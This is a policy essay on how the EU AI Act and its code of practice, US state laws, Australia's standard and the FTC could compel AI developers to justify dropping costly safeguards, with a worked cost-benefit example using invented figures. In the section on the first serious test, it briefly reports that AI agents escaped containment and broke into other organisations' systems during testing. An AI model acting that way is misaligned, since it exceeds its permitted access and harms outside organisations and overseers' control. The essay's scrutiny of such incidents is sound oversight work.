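The safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies fall under a different part of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate that risk and to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code sets out how developers can show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

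The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) does not name cost as a ground for weaker protection. Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first take action, such as restricting the model or adding safeguards. A developer that finds a necessary safeguard infeasible therefore has to hold the model back or find another way to make the risk acceptable.

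The code lists security measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored model weights and background checks for staff. Under Measure 6.2, a developer may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, for example because its computer systems are unusual. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to justify the alternative to the AI Office.

Cost can therefore affect which of two equally protective measures a developer chooses. Suppose a listed measure costs €20 million and another would protect the weights just as well for €5 million. The developer may choose the cheaper one, and the code also encourages more efficient methods that others could adopt. The saving would not justify the cheaper measure if it left the weights easier to steal.

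Several other provisions might look like cost exemptions:

- The code requires measures to be proportionate, but to the risk and not to the developer's budget.
- Small firms may write less detailed reports and comply in simpler ways. This reduces their paperwork without making a dangerous model acceptable.
- A developer may phase in security as its model becomes more capable.
- A model less capable than one that anybody can already download is exempt from the security commitment, because stealing it would give a thief little.

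The last exemption is a form of the marginal risk argument. It is much narrower than the argument Anthropic makes about its rivals, because it applies only when a more capable model is already freely available.

The code also defines "state of the art" more strictly than the marking guidelines do, as the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A developer that rejects a safeguard because no rival uses it would have a weaker argument under the code. A company that assumes the phrase means the same thing in both EU documents could prepare the wrong evidence.

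### The code's one procedure for infeasibility

The code normally requires independent experts to test a model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe. A developer that fails to appoint qualified evaluators may go without them if it began looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

The developer must then justify the lack of an evaluator in its report to the AI Office. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so not having an evaluator counts against the model. This procedure defines what qualifies as a genuine attempt to find one. A regulator could use the same approach for other safeguards. For instance, a developer that could not complete a security test in time would have to show when it started and then treat its security as less certain.

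### What developers must tell the AI Office

A developer sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how the developer reached its decision, and what would invalidate that explanation. Measure 7.7 requires an unredacted version, except where national security law demands redactions. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it may let the developer send the full report up to 15 working days late, but the developer must immediately send an interim version explaining why the risks are acceptable.

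The report must also describe the attackers the developer is defending against. These must include insiders, such as senior researchers, and outside criminals with roughly the strength of ten experienced professionals and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. A developer that removes sophisticated insiders from its own security standard, as Anthropic did in May 2025, must still address insiders under the code. It is less clear whether a developer must plan for state-backed thieves, because the code leaves it to the developer to include "other expected threat actors" in light of what its models can do.

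The code requires some of the evidence on timing that is missing from Karnofsky's claim about state-proof security. Developers must estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk and state their assumptions. They must also describe new safeguards they intend to use over the next six months or so. However, the code does not require a schedule showing how long a distant goal such as SL4 would take or what would speed it up, so the AI Office could learn when a developer expects to need that protection but not when it could be ready.

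If the developer relaxes a threshold, it must send the AI Office the revised framework, with the reasons for the change, within five working days of confirming the revision. It must also keep track of its key safety decisions so that it can supply the evidence on request.

### How cost can stay hidden

The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them, use measurable levels of capability for the main risks and leave a safety margin. But a developer worried about the cost of a safeguard could choose a higher threshold, and its report might not mention the cost.

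The code may even encourage developers to argue about risk instead of cost. A developer that admits a safeguard is needed but says it costs too much has no ground for proceeding, whereas it can proceed if it argues convincingly that the risk is acceptable without the safeguard. A sensible company will therefore argue about risk, and the AI Office will receive little evidence about cost. American drug makers have a similar choice when they can request a waiver on a ground that doesn't require them to publish their failed experiments.

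Allowing developers to cite cost would make their explanations more honest, but it would also give them a new excuse. The AI Office can avoid this trade-off by asking for cost information without accepting cost as a reason. Measure 8.2 requires a developer's management to allocate appropriate staff, money and computing power to the people responsible for managing risk. The AI Office therefore has good reason to request budgets and staffing plans to check compliance. It could then compare what a developer spent on security with what the developer says it could not achieve.

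### Requests and fines since August 2026

Until recently, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, but that Anthropic had not yet given access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer,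 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its global turnover. If the Commission had asked for every cost estimate, a developer could therefore be fined for not disclosing a lower one in an engineer's files.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

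None of these descriptions mentions the cost of safeguards. The Commission could probably ask about it, especially when a developer has already cited cost. Developers might object that cost is irrelevant because it doesn't excuse noncompliance under the code, and the Commission would then have to explain why budgets help it judge compliance. The safest request would be for information about the resources that Measure 8.2 requires.

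The AI Office also has other sources of information. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a scientific adviser to support testing. Companies that build on a model may know how much its safety filter slows it down. An employee of the developer may know that a project described as impossible was never given any staff.

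### The first serious test

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which gave the Commission a reason to use its powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to both companies about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office did this after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. METR and Redwood also had to ask OpenAI for missing records, but the AI Office can fine a company that doesn't comply with such a request.

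On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The question also matters for infeasibility claims, because some of the most expensive safeguards, such as securing model weights and containing agents, protect models before release. If the Act does not cover that stage, a developer could refuse to explain why it did not use them.

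The Commission also faces political pressure. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and that the proceedings could increase tensions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. Developers have less reason to disclose evidence if they expect the Commission to back down, as American carmakers might have expected EPA to do in 1973.

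### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. These developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the law does not set the level of safety a framework must achieve. A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can leave it out of its framework from the start. If it drops the safeguard later, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification for the change.

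The justification need not include a cost estimate, but the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that publicly called a safeguard impossible while its engineers had a working version might break this rule, but one that merely made an optimistic or pessimistic forecast probably would not.

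California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes that in in less than 20 minutes. Such a fine is unlikely to make a large developer reveal evidence that could delay a valuable model, though the bad publicity might.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer could have had to defend in court its decision to leave out a safeguard. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

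Illinois will require audits from 2028 under SB 315, and the auditors could find budgets and project schedules that would help test an infeasibility claim. But their job is to check whether a developer followed its procedures, so someone else would have to decide whether the developer could have afforded a safeguard it never promised.

### Australia's report on infeasibility

Australia's industry standard for designated internet services, which has applied since December 2024, deals with child sexual abuse and terrorist material. It covers platforms that distribute AI models and some generative AI services. Some of its duties, such as detecting known abuse images, apply only where they are technically feasible and reasonably practicable. A provider that cannot meet such a duty must take appropriate alternative action.

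Under the Australian standard, a provider deciding what is technically feasible considers the expected financial cost and whether the provider can reasonably be expected to bear it, given the risk to Australian users. The EU's marking guidelines exclude a provider's own resources from feasibility and consider cost separately. A company could therefore correctly call the same measure "technically infeasible" in Australia and feasible but disproportionately expensive in Europe. Regulators comparing such claims would need to see the reasons behind them.

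The eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the standard, can order a provider to report the cases in which compliance was not feasible or practicable and what it did instead. This is the most direct requirement for evidence of infeasibility in any of these rules. The maximum penalty for breaking the standard is A$49.5 million.

The standard was not written to address SL4 or safeguards against biological weapons and would not help with them, but its procedure would work for both. Providers do not need advance permission, so there is no queue of applications like the ones under REACH, and they know that the regulator may later ask what they tried. The weakness is that the public may never learn about the claim if the regulator doesn't publish the report.

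### What the US federal government can demand

No federal law requires AI developers to meet a safety threshold for catastrophic risks or to justify falling short of one. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results and how they protected model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

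The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still order companies to answer questions about their business, even when it does not suspect a violation. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots. It could also ask AI developers what their safeguards cost, much as EPA once asked oil and gas operators about methane controls. The fine for failing to file a response is under $1,000 a day, but a court can also order a company to comply.

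Congress may go further. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation lasting a year. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

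### Which rules compel the evidence

The table covers only rules that will be in force by January 2027, so it leaves out the Illinois audits and the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. A rule can require a developer to give reasons without requiring figures.

| Rule | Evidence of cost or infeasibility | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | No routine filing; the Commission expects companies outside the marking code to explain gaps | National authorities or the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
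| EU code for general-purpose models | Reasons for accepting risk, using alternative security measures or lacking outside evaluators; no cost figures | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | None for breaking the code itself; €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the Act |
| EU information requests to model developers | Whatever the Commission needs to check compliance, which could include costs | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
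| California's SB 53 | A justification for material changes to a safety framework; no cost figures | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | The public and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Australia's standard for designated internet services | A report on infeasible or impracticable duties, if the regulator orders one | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.5 million |
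| US FTC orders | Answers to the FTC's questions, which could include costs | FTC | Under $1,000 a day, plus a possible court order |

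## What would an adequate evidence file contain?

An adequate file would let an outsider redo the developer's calculation and see which figures determine the result. The 1949 judgment behind British safety law similarly held, in a passage that HSE quotes, that "a computation must be made by the owner". No AI law routinely requires such a file, but each part of one has a precedent.

| Part of the file | What the developer sets out | Precedent |
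|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The old and new wording, and the reason for the change | California's SB 53, which requires a justification for material changes to a safety framework |
| Alternatives | Every option it considered, and why it rejected each | The analysis of alternatives under REACH |
| Cost by component | Computing, engineering, delay and lost usefulness, each with its source | The quotes and accounts in an American captioning petition |
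| Remaining risk | The risk with and without the safeguard | The accident analyses that owners of American nuclear plants publish |
| Rivals | Who already has the safeguard, and what it cost them | Anthropic's rules for the marginal risk argument |
| Uncertainty | A range for each figure, and the value at which the decision changes | The sensitivity analysis that HSE expects from a firm refusing a measure |
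| Independent check | Who reviewed the file, what they saw and where they disagreed | The expert committees that examine REACH applications |
| Expiry date | When the exemption ends, and what would end it sooner | The two-year captioning exemption for JBTV |
| Public summary | The claim, a cost range and the rejected options | The FDA's duty to publish a drug maker's reasons for failing to make a children's formulation |

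### An invented example

Suppose an AI developer spends $2 billion a year on serving a model to its customers. Its safety policy requires a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and it wants to drop that requirement. The filter would add 5% to the cost of serving the model, or $100 million a year. The developer estimates that it would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That is a reduction of 1 in 20,000, worth $50 million a year, so the filter costs twice its benefit. (All these figures are invented.)

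Under the British test with a disproportion factor of 3, the developer must spend up to $150 million, so it must install the filter.

If the filter instead adds 25%, it costs $500 million a year, ten times its benefit, and the refusal stands. The decision changes at an overhead of 7.5%, and only the developer has measured the overhead. A developer that reports 8% when the true figure is 5% saves $100 million a year by not running the filter.

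The calculation also works in reverse. Dividing the cost by the product of the disproportion factor and the size of the harm gives the smallest risk reduction that would oblige the developer to act. For the filter, this break-even point is 1 in 30,000 a year with a 5% overhead and 1 in 6,000 with a 25% overhead. A regulator therefore only has to decide whether the reduction is larger or smaller than the break-even point, without agreeing that it is exactly 1 in 20,000.

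*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of hazardous industrial sites, reaches the same kind of ratio by counting lives. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a $1 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. A filter that cuts its yearly probability by 1 in 20,000 prevents the equivalent of five deaths a year on average, at a cost of $20 million each. The cost is again twice the benefit, but some readers will find a cost per death easier to judge than a fraction of a trillion dollars.

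### Which disproportion factor?

A factor of 3 is a fairly lenient choice for this example. In the rules of thumb that ONR repeats, the factor is at most 3 for risks to workers and around 10 for higher risks to the public. HSE's note for inspectors uses a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. The factor for risks in between is a matter of professional judgement.

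A factor of 10 raises the most the developer must spend to $500 million, which is what the filter costs at a 25% overhead. The refusal would then be borderline, and a small saving elsewhere in the business would make it unjustified. At a 5% overhead, the developer would probably have to install the filter even at the low end of HSE's range. HSE tells inspectors that a ratio of 2 may not differ significantly from 1 once they allow for uncertainty.

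HSE's documents differ slightly on the top of the range. Its checklist for cost-benefit analysis calls a factor above 10 unlikely, whereas the inspectors' note treats 10 as a minimum at the boundary. But HSE says that the owner of the chemical plant in its example, where an explosion would kill 20 people, would have to justify using a factor below 10. An AI developer that used 3 for a catastrophe thousands of times larger should have to justify that choice too.

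The factor may also change. If the proportionality test that Nail describes meant a factor of 1, the limit in the example would fall to $50 million, and the developer could refuse the filter even at a 5% overhead. The UK government has promised that its new legal definition will not reduce protection for workers or the public, which would be hard to reconcile with such a large change. An AI regulator could avoid a dispute over the factor by publishing it before anyone applies. Otherwise, developers should show the result for several factors.

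### When the risk estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

According to HSE's note for inspectors, estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by "an order of magnitude or more". The note covers chemical plants and similar sites, which engineers understand far better than frontier AI. The table shows how an error of that size changes the example, with a factor of 3.

| Yearly risk reduction | Benefit | Most the developer must spend | 5% overhead ($100 million) | 25% overhead ($500 million) |
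|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $500 million | $1.5 billion | Must install | Must install |
| 1 in 20,000 | $50 million | $150 million | Must install | May refuse |
| 1 in 200,000 | $5 million | $15 million | May refuse | May refuse |

A tenfold error in the developer's estimate of how much the safeguard reduces the risk can reverse either decision. Even the cheap filter is not worth its cost if the true reduction is a tenth of the estimate, and the developer must install even the expensive one if the true reduction is ten times the estimate.

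Under HSE's rule, a measure should be refused only if its cost exceeds the limit by more than the uncertainty in the inputs, which favours safety in most such cases. The expensive filter costs 3.3 times the $150 million limit, so refusing it is justified only if the risk estimate is accurate to within about that factor. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, refusal would be justified only if the filter cost more than $1.5 billion, or three-quarters of the total cost of serving the model.

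Averaging the three rows gives a similar answer, so this may be less harsh than it seems. If a regulator considers the rows equally likely, the expected benefit is $185 million, compared with $50 million in the middle row, because the high estimate raises the average far more than the low one reduces it. The limit becomes $555 million, and the developer must install the expensive filter. A critic could fairly object that this result depends on which rows the regulator chose. Adding a more pessimistic row would raise the average further, so the file should explain why its range stops where it does.

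### Filling in the rest of the file

The developer should first say why it is relaxing the threshold. HSE's note treats relaxing controls as exceptional, and in both of its examples the danger has shrunk. The developer should submit test results if it has found its model less dangerous than it feared, and costs if it finds the filter too expensive. If it gives both reasons, a reviewer needs to know whether either would be enough on its own.

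The list of alternatives should include partial measures, as ONR expects of nuclear operators. In the example, a crude first filter might cost $10 million a year and send a tenth of conversations to the expensive filter, which would then cost $50 million instead of $500 million. Together the two filters would cost $60 million. If they achieved 80% of the risk reduction, the benefit would be $40 million and the ratio of cost to benefit would be 1.5, so the developer would have to adopt them even though it could refuse to run the expensive filter on every conversation. ONR also points out that a firm can sometimes install a quick, simple measure while it works on a better one.

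HSE wants firms to compare every option with the same baseline. Otherwise, a developer could make the partial filter look useless by measuring its benefit against a system that already included other planned improvements.

The file should list costs on several lines because a single total can hide an accounting choice. Suppose the cheap filter also needs $90 million of engineering. If the developer charges all of this to the first year, that year's cost is $190 million, 3.8 times the benefit, and the developer may refuse to install the filter. If it spreads the $90 million over three years of use, the cost is $130 million a year, 2.6 times the benefit, and it must install the filter (ignoring interest). HSE's guidance supports spreading the cost, since it uses average yearly costs and benefits over the whole period of the analysis. A developer that plans to reuse the filter on its next model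 should therefore not charge the whole engineering cost to the current one.

A developer can also legitimately count lost usefulness against a measure. The Ministry of Defence (2019) counts a loss of defence capability alongside money when it decides whether a further safety measure is grossly disproportionate, and HSE lets firms count production they lose because a measure slows them down. If the filter refused so many harmless requests that the developer lost $60 million a year in profit, the total cost would rise from $100 million to $160 million, or 3.2 times the benefit, which would be enough to justify rejecting the filter. The file should therefore include the rate of false refusals and evidence that customers left because of them.

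When lost production strongly influences the decision, HSE also requires the firm to show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the result. An AI developer that cites the cost of delay should likewise explain why it cannot add the safeguard when it next replaces the model.

The remaining risk needs a separate entry because the risk reduction alone doesn't show how dangerous a model still is. If another model's yearly chance of catastrophe started at 1 in 100 and fell by 1 in 20,000, the cost-benefit ratio would be the same as in the example. But that model would still be about 200 times as dangerous as the example model with its filter.

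The file should cover what rivals do, partly as evidence of cost. The developer may also argue that a hostile country would overtake it if it slowed down, but a safety regulator may have no authority to judge that. ONR says it cannot lawfully weigh national considerations such as "defence of the realm" or "keeping the lights on". The UK government plans to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth. Until an AI regulator has a similar power, the developer should keep this argument out of the safety calculation and make it to ministers.

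The independent reviewer should concentrate on the figures where the smallest error would change the decision. In the example, this means establishing whether the overhead is above or below 7.5%, which is easier than measuring it exactly. The review may need an economist as well as engineers. ONR, the nuclear regulator, has accepted NERA's recommendations to use more economic advice and encourage more comment from outsiders, so a new AI regulator will need this help too.

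The reviewer could also write a case against the infeasibility claim. Feakins and colleagues discuss a proposal to review "risk cases", which argue that an AI system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. They object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases. A short opposing case still seems worthwhile for an infeasibility claim, because the developer chose which options to price. An engineer could describe the cheapest way they know to implement the measure and estimate its cost.

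An exemption should expire because the cost of a safeguard can fall quickly, as it did for Anthropic's filters. If the overhead in the example fell to 1%, the yearly cost would be $20 million, which is less than the benefit, so the developer would have no excuse under any disproportion factor. The exemption might last six months and end sooner if a rival published a cheaper method. A developer that wants a longer exemption because it will soon retire the model should have to commit to a retirement date. ONR may accept such an argument about an ageing nuclear plant, but only if the closing date is irrevocable.

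The public summary could be modelled on Britain's nuclear reforms. The UK government agrees that developers should publish rough cost estimates for environmental measures that could cost more than £500,000, and explain why each is proportionate. The government wants to encourage cheaper measures, whereas an AI regulator would want to expose poorly justified refusals, but readers need much the same information for both. The developer in the example could publish the $150 million limit and say that the measure would cost more than that, without revealing what it spends on serving its model.

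### Can anyone estimate the risk?

A critic could object that the 1 in 20,000 is a guess, so everything calculated from it is also a guess. Much of this concern appears in published proposals for AI. Koessler and colleagues call AI risk estimates "still highly unreliable" and recommend using them to inform decisions but not to determine them. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend adding margins of safety and using qualitative assessments alongside the numbers.

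Comparing estimates with the break-even point partly resolves this objection. Suppose one expert thinks the cheap filter would cut the yearly risk by 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 20,000. Both figures are above the break-even point of 1 in 30,000, so the experts agree that the developer should install the filter, and the regulator doesn't have to decide whose estimate is right.

If a third expert says 1 in a million, the calculation no longer gives a clear answer, and the regulator needs a rule for acting without one. HSE's inspectors apply the precautionary principle if there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur and the evidence is too uncertain to rule out a measure on cost grounds. A plausible causal explanation can count as good reason, so nobody has to wait for an accident. The firm should then adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight. This leaves room for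 judgement, but it stops a developer from using uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

For the very largest harms, the objection is mostly right. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even point for the expensive filter falls from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 600,000 a year. No test of a model could show whether the filter was above or below that point.

Koessler and colleagues propose a better approach for such cases. A regulator or company would use rough risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. It would then rely mainly on tests of whether a model has crossed them. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. The cost section of the file would then help in choosing between adequate safeguards, but would no longer determine whether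 the developer needs one.

### Will anyone read the file?

Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and the UK government now calls them "excessively detailed". It complains that consultancies write them to tick boxes for regulators, and it wants concise statements that the operators themselves understand. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that senior executives from site operators have committed to simplifying safety cases so that they are again "practical and usable documents". If an industry with 60 years' experience has this problem, AI developers could easily have it too.

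Feakins and colleagues recommend collecting evidence throughout a system's life, not just at release. Aerospace engineers, for example, rely on safe design decisions as well as tests. For an infeasibility claim, this means collecting the budgets, test logs and rejected designs as engineers produce them. A file built this way takes less effort than one reconstructed later and is harder to tailor to the desired conclusion.

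The file's length is a separate problem. HSE says many decisions need only a simple comparison of costs and benefits, and it reserves more rigorous analysis for major risks. ONR's inspectors check a sample of a safety case and apply more scrutiny where the risk is higher. An AI developer could put the figures that determine the result on the first page and attach the data and a working spreadsheet. In the example, those figures are the cost, the risk reduction, the disproportion factor and the break-even point. A regulator with few staff could spend most of its time on the overhead.

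An adequate file would include the inputs to its analysis, even if that makes the attachments long. New York could challenge the Indian Point analysis only because it could examine the assumptions. Long attachments are useful if the first page gives the source of each figure and the regulator recalculates some of the figures.

### Should some thresholds ignore cost?

Some people would object to putting a price on a catastrophe at all. They would say that if a safeguard might prevent mass deaths, a company should not be able to avoid it by showing that it is expensive.

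Regulators already accept this for some risks. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes Britain's pass-or-fail test for the population around a proposed nuclear reactor. The test counts people within 30 kilometres and gives more weight to those who live closer. Its benchmarks are equivalent to 1,000 people per square kilometre overall and 5,000 in any one direction. A developer cannot make a failing site pass by showing that another site would cost more.

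British safety guidance combines a limit on tolerable risk with the test of gross disproportion, so a risk can be unacceptable even if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges the risk from an ageing plant intolerable, it expects the operator to stop running the plant unless there is no safer alternative.

The file should therefore compare the remaining risk with the absolute limit before discussing cost. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 1 in 5,000 a year. The model in the example has a risk of 1 in 10,000 without the filter, so its developer may argue about cost. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to bring it below the limit or withdraw the model, and proof that no safeguard could reduce the risk enough would be a reason to withdraw it.

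Absolute limits make the rules predictable, but they can be crude. For instance, the weights in the reactor test assume that nobody takes protective measures after an accident. The UK government has promised to revise the test so that more sites become suitable for reactors. Economic pressure can evidently change even an absolute limit, but the government is changing this one openly and for every developer, which is better than letting each company negotiate its own exception.

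AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Raman and colleagues want many groups to help set thresholds for intolerable risk, but do not set any themselves. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide. Until a regulator does, each developer can choose where intolerable risk begins, and one that sets the limit high enough can always argue about cost.
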